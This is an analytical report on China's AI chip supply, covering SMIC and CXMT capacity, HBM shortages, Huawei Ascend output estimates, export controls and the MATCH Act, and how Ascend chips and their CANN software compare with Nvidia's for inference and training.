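SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on 7-nanometer-class processes. Despite the name, the finest wires are about 20 nanometers wide. SMIC can still print them with DUV scanners by patterning the same layer more than once. For example, it can print and etch every other line, then print the missing lines in the gaps. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. TSMC showed that this approach works when it made its first 7-nanometer chips with DUV scanners in 2018.

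Exposing a layer several times is expensive, though. It takes more scanner time, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. Each repetition also adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and the patterns must line up to within a few nanometers. If 100 extra steps each ruin 0.1% of the dies, the factory loses about 10% of them.

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chips, if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies working.

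That helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the yield would be 18% for the larger die, or about 14 good dies per wafer, and 35% for the smaller one, or about 50 per wafer. Actual yields may be higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached nearly 40%.

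### Are there enough wafers?

At 50 good dies per wafer, making 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. Even at a 10% yield, it would take fewer than 18,000 a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips of this class at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It concluded that SMIC would stop being Huawei's bottleneck.

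More recent reports from China are less optimistic. According to Huxiu's *Selling Chips Beats Competing on Models* (2026), SMIC's N+2 process, an older 7-nanometer-class line, can supply about 2.6 million chips, about 40% short of demand. Huawei has reserved about 43% of that capacity under long-term contracts. Huxiu doesn't say whether the 2.6 million are dies or finished chips, and the two counts can differ by up to a factor of two.

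Both accounts can be partly right. SMIC may have enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips but not for everyone's, since Huawei's phone chips and other designers' AI chips need the same kind of production line. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by rebalancing its commitments to other important customers. Capacity estimates may also count machines that are installed but not yet running well.

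Huawei has also had a large stock of dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had obtained more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies despite the export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock was enough for about 1.45 million chips. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, so SMIC must now make nearly all of Huawei's new dies.

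Production is also slow. JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, SMIC would have to start a wafer by about April 2027 for the chips to be ready that year.

### The memory shortage

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make. Manufacturers thin memory dies to a fraction of their normal thickness, stack eight or more, and connect them with thousands of vertical copper channels, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

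Chinese companies bought as much foreign HBM as they could before the December 2024 export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Wccftech reports that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China.

Epoch AI estimates that if 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, the company had about 166 million gigabytes of memory. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million, assuming that one in five chips failed during packaging. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stock in 2026.

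It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, most of them without Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures speculative, and inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's memory. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Huawei avoided the HBM shortage with that chip by accepting less than half the 950DT's memory bandwidth, which limits the tasks the chip is suited to.

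Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, so CXMT can move wafers from one product to the other. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much.

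Epoch AI treats those figures as year-end rates and assumes five months from wafer to finished AI chip. Applying the same method to 2027 gives about 3.6 times as many HBM wafers as in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% to 70% as other Chinese designers compete for that output. Chinese HBM would then support about 800,000 chips of the 950DT's size in 2027.

If Huawei also made another 750,000 of the 950PR, it would produce about 1.55 million chips in 2027, hardly more than in 2026. CXMT's additional HBM would mostly replace the foreign supply that Huawei had used up. Better yields, more smuggling or more chips with slower memory could raise the total. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, would not help much with the shortage, because Huawei plans to give it twice the memory along with twice the speed.

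Epoch AI estimates that by 2028, Chinese HBM could support Huawei chips with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s. That is roughly 2 million chips like the 950DT.

Packaging is probably a smaller problem. US rules bar Huawei from TSMC's advanced packaging lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. But Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the tools. Still, each packaging failure can waste two good dies and all the memory beside them. Huxiu's *Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu Show Their Hands on Chinese AI Chips* (2026) lists packaging alongside wafers as a limit on shipments.

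### How many chips are Chinese companies making?

The research firm IDC publishes the most detailed counts. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* gives its figures for 2025, when Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips, or 41% of the Chinese market. ifeng's *IDC: Nvidia's Share of China's Data Center AI Chips Falls to 34%* (2026) has those for the first half of 2026:

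| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 141,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 60,000 |

The 2025 figure for Hygon and the 2026 figures for every company except Huawei are calculated from rounded market shares, so they could be off by 10,000 chips or more. Doubling the first-half total gives about 1.9 million chips for the five companies in 2026, 37% more than they shipped in 2025.

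DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts faster growth, with Chinese companies shipping 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136%, and Huawei supplying more than half. That growth rate implies only about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's count, which evidently includes many weaker chips. Because DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips, part of the growth it forecasts may come from companies replacing older designs with better ones.

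Estimates of Huawei's AI chips for 2025 are close: 800,000 from Epoch AI, 805,000 from SemiAnalysis and 812,000 from IDC. The figures for 2026 differ more. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million finished chips. A 2025 Bloomberg report said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend line, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Most of the finished chips contain two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 to 1 million chips.

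IDC's count is consistent with a total between those two. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of 2026, over 60% more than in the first. It could come close if the 950DT, which was due in the fourth quarter, shipped in large numbers.

Estimates of Cambricon's output vary even more. JPMorgan estimated that the company would get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. IDC's count for 2025 was much higher, at 116,000 cards, probably because it included smaller chips and sales from inventory. Cambricon reportedly wants to make 500,000 in 2026. It shipped about 100,000 in the first half, so it will almost certainly miss that target and may miss JPMorgan's forecast too.

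Demand for Chinese AI chips appears to exceed supply. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) reports that Cambricon's revenue and profit both more than doubled in the first half of the year. Huxiu's October article says that orders for Chinese AI chips exceed supply more than tenfold and that buyers wait over a year. Some customers probably order from several suppliers at once, so real demand is lower than the orders suggest. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company could not meet even domestic demand, according to SETN's *China's Nvidia? Huawei Says Its AI Chip Will Launch Early* (2026).

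### How many would the plan need?

The plan would spend an average of 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year. Its budget has no published breakdown, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion, or 58% to 70%, went to Nvidia. That share includes Nvidia's network equipment, so 60%, near the low end, is a reasonable starting point for chips.

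Spending on AI chips under the plan would then be about $35 billion a year. If the 80% rule applies to chips by value, $28 billion of that would go to Chinese chips. At the price Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, about $20,000, that would buy about 1.4 million chips a year.

On the supply side, DIGITIMES's forecast gives 2.12 million chips in 2026. No published count divides them between private buyers and everyone else. If private companies take half, about 1.06 million remain, or 75% of what the plan needs. The table changes one assumption at a time:

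| Assumption | Chips needed per year (millions) | Chips left for the plan (millions) | Share of need covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.42 | 1.06 | 75% |
| Chips take 40% of spending | 0.94 | 1.06 | 112% |
| All chips must be Chinese | 1.77 | 1.06 | 60% |
| Average price is $8,000 | 3.54 | 1.06 | 30% |
| Private companies take 30% | 1.42 | 1.49 | 105% |
| Private companies take 70% | 1.42 | 0.64 | 45% |
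| Chinese output doubles | 1.42 | 2.12 | 150% |

The price per chip matters most in this calculation. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which works out to about $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. The average is low partly because half of those chips are 950PRs, which use cheaper memory. A lower price makes the calculated shortage worse, because the same budget would pay for more chips and China can't make that many.

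Comparing planned spending with chip sales avoids the problem. If Huawei sells $12 billion of AI chips in 2026 and has about half of the Chinese industry's sales, the whole industry sells roughly $24 billion that year. The plan would spend $28 billion on Chinese chips, which is more than the industry's entire 2026 output, even before counting purchases by private companies.

The starting case also overstates the usable supply because it assumes all 2.12 million chips are interchangeable. The $20,000 price is based on Huawei's 950DT, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just 320,000 of those in 2026. Most of the other chips have slower memory or come from the foreign stock that is running out. The half that private companies don't take would also have to supply banks, universities and government offices outside the plan.

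Private companies may well take more than half. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and equal to about a fifth of the plan's yearly budget. According to Huxiu's November article, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said most of the company's new AI chips in 2027 and 2028 would come from T-Head. He said Alibaba would also buy widely from other Chinese brands for inference. The US rule on overseas data centers gives both companies more reason to buy at home.

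State buyers can compete for some of these chips, because private companies' chip units also sell to customers other than their parents. Baidu's Kunlunxin, for example, won 70% to 100% of several lots in a China Mobile tender, Huxiu reported in October. Beijing could also tell suppliers to serve the plan first, but that would leave the companies that build China's leading AI models short of chips.

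Spreading the plan over several years makes it easier to supply. Chinese output would have to grow by about 15% a year from DIGITIMES's 2026 level, assuming the plan runs from 2026 to 2030 and needs about 7.1 million Chinese chips in total, and private buyers keep taking half. That looks achievable, even if memory supply limits growth in 2027. But at $8,000 a chip, the plan would need 17.7 million chips, and output would have to grow by more than 60% a year.

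The agencies could therefore spend slowly at first and buy most of the chips after 2028, when CXMT should be making far more HBM. If they spent the money evenly, early shortages would push up prices, and the same budget would buy less computing power.

### What the controls on chipmaking tools have done

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, but their rules differ. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that US controls had slowed China's progress but that gaps and uneven enforcement still let China expand production. He blamed the Netherlands and Japan in particular for not fully matching US controls on advanced Chinese factories, which can still get some tools, parts and servicing from US allies.

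The lack of EUV has had the clearest effect. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process until at least the end of the decade, which fits about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC's best process. China can still increase its production of AI chips, but each wafer will provide less computing power than one from TSMC.

The controls have been much less effective at limiting how many wafers China can produce, because China bought large numbers of DUV scanners and other tools before the rules tightened and kept buying those that remained legal. Factories use much of the same equipment for older and 7-nanometer chips. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC buildings connected by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building works on advanced chips and is on the US Entity List. The other officially makes older chips and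 could import tools that the first could not. SemiAnalysis argues that SMIC uses the track to share equipment between the buildings, although the layout alone does not prove it.

HBM is more exposed to the controls because CXMT needs new tools to expand. According to Epoch AI, US rules cover American machines that etch the vertical channels in a memory stack or fill them with metal, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its etching machines to China. Most tools for thinning, cutting and bonding dies remain uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

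China is also replacing foreign chipmaking tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies are already competitive in etching and cleaning. In March 2026, Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, unveiled a machine for bonding dies. Huawei has backed its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is building chip factories that could eventually match or exceed SMIC's.

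Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion DUV scanner, made by a company with links to SiCarrier. The scanner was designed for 28-nanometer chips, but SMIC hoped to use it to make 7-nanometer chips by patterning the same layer more than once. A scanner that works in a trial may still be too slow or unreliable for mass production.

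Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's goal was to make chips with it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects useful Chinese EUV machines only after 2030. If either of the later estimates is right, the machines would come too late to supply many chips for a five-year plan that began in 2026.

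### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress would close many of the gaps McGuire described. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a Senate version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April, according to The Next Web.

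The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and their subsidiaries. TrendForce notes that naming whole companies would stop SMIC from importing tools for an older factory and moving them to an advanced one. The bill would also stop foreign companies from maintaining or upgrading machines the listed firms already have.

The US bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US controls. If they did not, the United States would restrict their toolmakers itself (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it.

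ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the servicing ban would matter most. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories because advanced tools need constant maintenance. A ban on new scanners would mainly affect factories that open a year or more later, while a ban on servicing could lower yields at existing ones within months. But Chinese engineers have had years to prepare and may be able to do some of the work with stockpiled parts.

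The restrictions on CXMT could matter more to the plan than those on SMIC. SMIC probably has enough machines to make the dies Huawei needs, but CXMT has to more than triple its HBM production between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 to meet SemiAnalysis's forecast. If the bill kept CXMT's production at the level expected for 2026, Chinese HBM would be enough for perhaps 700,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips a year at current yields. Even if private buyers took none of those chips, the plan would have only about half the number it needs.

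Congress has not yet passed the bill. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

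*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the three measures. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law. The final bill must still include the act, both chambers must pass the bill, and President Trump must sign it. Because of the 150-day period for allies, the strictest limits on Dutch and Japanese companies would probably not apply before the middle of 2027.

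## Can Chinese AI chips do the work of Nvidia's?

Chinese AI chips can run most models for users, and developers have trained some fairly large models on them. There is no good public evidence yet that they can handle the very largest training runs. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, which takes more power. Its customers also must work with software much less mature than Nvidia's.

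### Chip against chip

Huawei's current chips are the older 910C and the newer generation, the 950PR and 950DT. The 910C figures below come mainly from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Huawei's Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) described the 950PR and 950DT in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), and Epoch AI adds details. Nvidia's figures come from its own specifications and Epoch AI, except for Rubin's power draw, which comes from press reports.

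| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 4-bit speed (same unit) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, one way (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 800 (at 16-bit) | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – |
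| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 700 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | due late 2026 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | 1.8 | 1,800–2,300 |

The links column shows one-way bandwidth, so the H200's figure is half the 900 gigabytes per second that Nvidia advertises. Xu gave no power draw for the Ascend chips.

The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 8-bit arithmetic and almost 7 times as fast at 4-bit, but has only twice the memory and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000, twice as much as a 950DT. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as Huawei, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

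Memory bandwidth matters so much because inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The model from earlier, with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, requires about 140 billion operations per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 1.4 quadrillion. At full speed, either version of the 950 would process that prompt in 1.4 seconds, an H200 in 0.7 seconds and a B300 in 0.3 seconds. During decode for a single user, memory bandwidth limits output to 23 tokens a second on the 950PR, 57 on the 950DT, 69 on the H200 and 114 on the B300.

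Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

Uko (2026) reports in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* that Huawei claims the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20. The 950PR has 3.4 times the H20's 8-bit speed but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Given the difference between the two stages, the claim is plausible for long prompts with short answers, but the H20 should be faster for a chatbot writing long answers to one user at a time.

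### Many slow chips in one machine

Huawei connects hundreds or thousands of chips so closely that software can treat them much like one computer. It calls such a system a SuperPoD. Nvidia does the same with 72 chips in a single rack, connected by copper cables. According to Xu, copper can join two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical fiber over longer distances.

The design suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. These contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and read, so individual chips can be weaker as long as the connections between them deliver tokens to the right experts quickly.

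The best-documented Huawei system is the Atlas 900 A3, which has 384 of the 910C chips in 16 racks. Huawei's cloud service sells access to it as the CloudMatrix 384. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an early Blackwell rack.

| | Atlas 900 A3 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 |
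| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | 145 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, per watt | 0.54 | 1.24 |

A PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much power. Nvidia's rack does 2.3 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system. It has only about 1.8 times as much memory bandwidth per watt, so Huawei's power disadvantage is smaller for decode.

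Newer systems are harder to compare without a figure for the 950's power draw. Huawei first publicly displayed a working Atlas 950, which had 1,024 chips, in July 2026, according to Tao Ran (2026) in *Signals from the Atlas 950 SuperPoD's First Appearance*. By September, systems using the 950 had entered commercial use, TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), but Huawei did not specify their size. Some may contain the 950PR rather than the 950DT, which wasn't due until the fourth quarter.

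| System | Status | Chips | 8-bit speed (EFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as displayed | 950 systems in commercial use by September 2026 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Atlas 950, full size | announced for late 2026 | 8,192 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Ascend 960 system | announced for 2027 | 4,096 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | shipping | 72 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | due late 2026 | 72 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

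Three GB300 racks have nearly the same 8-bit speed as the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei displayed, and together they draw roughly 420 kilowatts. If the Atlas 950 needs as much power per chip as the older system, it draws about 1.5 megawatts, more than three times as much. The real figure could be lower, because the 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's. A single Rubin rack would be faster than the displayed Atlas 950.

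Xu's comparison implies much the same. He said the full-size Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin rack, then called the NVL144, and 6.7 times its computing power. But the 144 in that name counts dies, and each Rubin chip has two. Counting whole chips, Huawei would need about 114 times as many to get 6.7 times the computing power, which makes each Rubin chip about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

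Connecting thousands of chips also makes the network less uniform. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed simultaneously, but the speed falls from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second when traffic leaves the rack. Huawei keeps fast links over a far larger group, but the full-size Atlas 950 connects its chips in layers, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Traffic between distant chips has to share links and may be delayed.

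Huawei says each chip can send 1 terabyte of data per second into the network, but a distant chip may receive data much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish how much data can pass between two halves of the system, which outsiders would need to know to judge the system.

Optical links use a lot of power, too. In the 960 system, Huawei plans to replace 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of a new type, which it says will save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips.

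Huawei expects the first version of the 960 chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, with up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Li Shuiqing (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 960 Supernode Arrives Early*. But the 960 system that Xu planned in 2025 had 15,488 chips, almost four times as many as the one Huawei announced a year later. A larger version may still follow, but neither the 950 nor the 960 system has yet appeared at the size Xu first described.

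### CUDA and CANN

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a large collection of tools and libraries. It includes kernels, routines tuned to do one operation quickly on a particular chip. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that calls the right kernels for them. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN.

Moving a model from Nvidia to Huawei chips can be fairly easy if CANN already has a good kernel for every operation, but developers have to replace any special kernels they wrote for Nvidia chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a technical report, describes a model that interprets and generates images and was trained and run entirely on Ascend chips. Loading one adapter library redirected the standard Nvidia calls, so the developers did not have to rewrite them throughout the code. But they had to rebuild part of the image decoder and the routine that runs the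 model's experts, because both relied on software for Nvidia chips.

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had a harder time running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 processors (*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, 2026). One version graded other models' answers on safety and values, and the other answered questions about images. Getting them to work took twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

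Some of the faults were hard to notice. When Yu split the image model between two groups of processors, the software merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate. The model kept running but produced corrupted output. In other cases, the system started normally and crashed only when it received a real request.

Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made serving faster. The grading service worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, each stream slowed to about a fifth of its earlier speed. Under sustained load, the processors sometimes failed with memory errors that were hard to diagnose. Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

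Both models eventually worked, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores in the tests Yu used to check the port. Yu concluded that engineering accounts for more of the cost of using these chips than hardware does. The study covers only one server with older chips and two unusually demanding models, and Yu did not run a controlled speed comparison with Nvidia's chips. A large cloud company, unlike a university lab, could also spread the cost of such fixes over thousands of servers.

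Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia. Its 950 chip supports a way of organizing calculations that CUDA also uses, which should make Nvidia code easier to adapt. Huawei (2026) says that CANN supports PyTorch and vLLM, and that all of CANN is now open source, so outside engineers can fix faults themselves. Huawei counted more than 3,500 monthly active developers in the CANN community in July 2026 and more than 5,000 in September, 61% of them from outside the company. The number grew quickly but is still far below the millions of CUDA developers that Nvidia counts, although Nvidia uses a different measure.

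### Long training runs

Training demands more of software and networks than inference does. An operator can restart one inference server while others keep serving users. In a training run, thousands of chips work in sync on the same model, and one failure can stop them all. The run then has to resume from the last saved copy of the model.

Failures are common on Nvidia chips as well. Tao notes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, almost eight times a day. Tao blames the network connecting the chips, but Meta attributed more than half of the interruptions to faulty chips or their memory, which a better network would not prevent.

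Slower chips make the problem worse because a developer needs more of them. Matching the 8-bit speed of Meta's cluster would take about 32,000 of the 950DT. At the same failure rate per chip, that cluster would be interrupted about 16 times a day, and one with 100,000 chips nearly 50 times, or about once every half hour. If each restart took ten minutes, the larger cluster would lose about a third of its time. Operators can reduce the loss with spare chips and faster restarts, but those also depend on good software.

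Even between failures, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Li reports that Huawei says its interconnect raises the share of the chips' theoretical speed used for the model's own calculations from 20% to 35% in clusters of 100,000 chips. That would have the same effect as adding 75,000 chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on a much smaller cluster, so Huawei's figure would be respectable if customers can reproduce it in real training runs.

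The main evidence that Huawei's chips cannot do the work of Nvidia's is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. The account comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources. It also concerns older chips and software, so it is weak evidence about the Ascend 950.

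### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

Developers do not always reveal which chips they used, and a statement that a model "supports" Chinese chips usually refers to inference. The following cases are among the clearer ones:

| Model | Type | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Language | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Technical report |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Language | About 6,000 Ascends | Technical report |
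| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Language | Nvidia H800s | Technical report |
| Baidu's Qianfan-VL (September 2025) | Images and text | Baidu's Kunlun P800s | Technical report |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image (January 2026) | Image generation | Ascends | Company statement |
| *Intern Lumina U2* (October 2026) | Images and text | Ascends | Technical report |

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can do this work is Pangu Ultra MoE, a model Huawei trained on its Ascend chips. It has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, so Ascend chips can evidently complete a large training run. Huawei reported using 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. But Huawei's engineers knew the hardware and could change CANN, the chips' software, when something broke, so an ordinary customer might not have been able to complete the same run.

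The last three models in the table are weaker evidence about whether Chinese chips can train leading language models. Developers of models that handle images often start from an existing language model that may have been trained on Nvidia chips. The speech-recognition company iFlytek has said since 2024 that it trains its Spark language models on Huawei hardware. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, so it had more reason than most companies to put up with the difficulties of using that hardware.

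The Information reported in 2025 that Alibaba was using its own chips to train smaller models but still relied on Nvidia's for its most advanced ones. Moonshot's recent hardware is disputed because financing filings indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers in China.

Chinese chips have a much better record in inference. Xu said Huawei's teams worked from January to April 2025 to get DeepSeek's models running well enough on the 910B and 910C to meet customers' needs. In August 2025, DeepSeek said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. Zhipu said its GLM-5 model, released in February 2026, could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and several other Chinese companies.

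Sales also suggest that customers find the chips useful. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. 1,000 full-size systems would contain 384,000 chips. Government pressure and the shortage of Nvidia chips probably account for some of those orders, and the deployed systems aren't necessarily in heavy use. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips in China on 30 September 2026 and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

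### Which jobs suit Chinese chips?

Chinese chips are best suited to inference, because operators can divide it among many separate machines, and a company that serves the same few models for months has to adapt its software only occasionally. Recommendation systems suit the 950PR because they need a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. Chinese chips are less suitable when users want very fast answers from a large model, because Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin have far more bandwidth. They are also a poor choice for running a new model design on the day of its release, before anyone has fixed the software. For most chatbots, document processing and government services, the main drawbacks of Chinese chips are extra power use and engineering work.

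Smaller training runs are feasible too, including adapting an existing model to a company's own data. Runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's are also feasible if the developer has expert help. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had the same combined 8-bit speed as about 4,100 of Huawei's 950DT chips, or four machines like the one Huawei displayed in July. If the Ascend software used the chips only half as efficiently, the developer would need about 8,200 of them, roughly one full-size Atlas 950. That would be expensive, but a large Chinese company could easily afford it.

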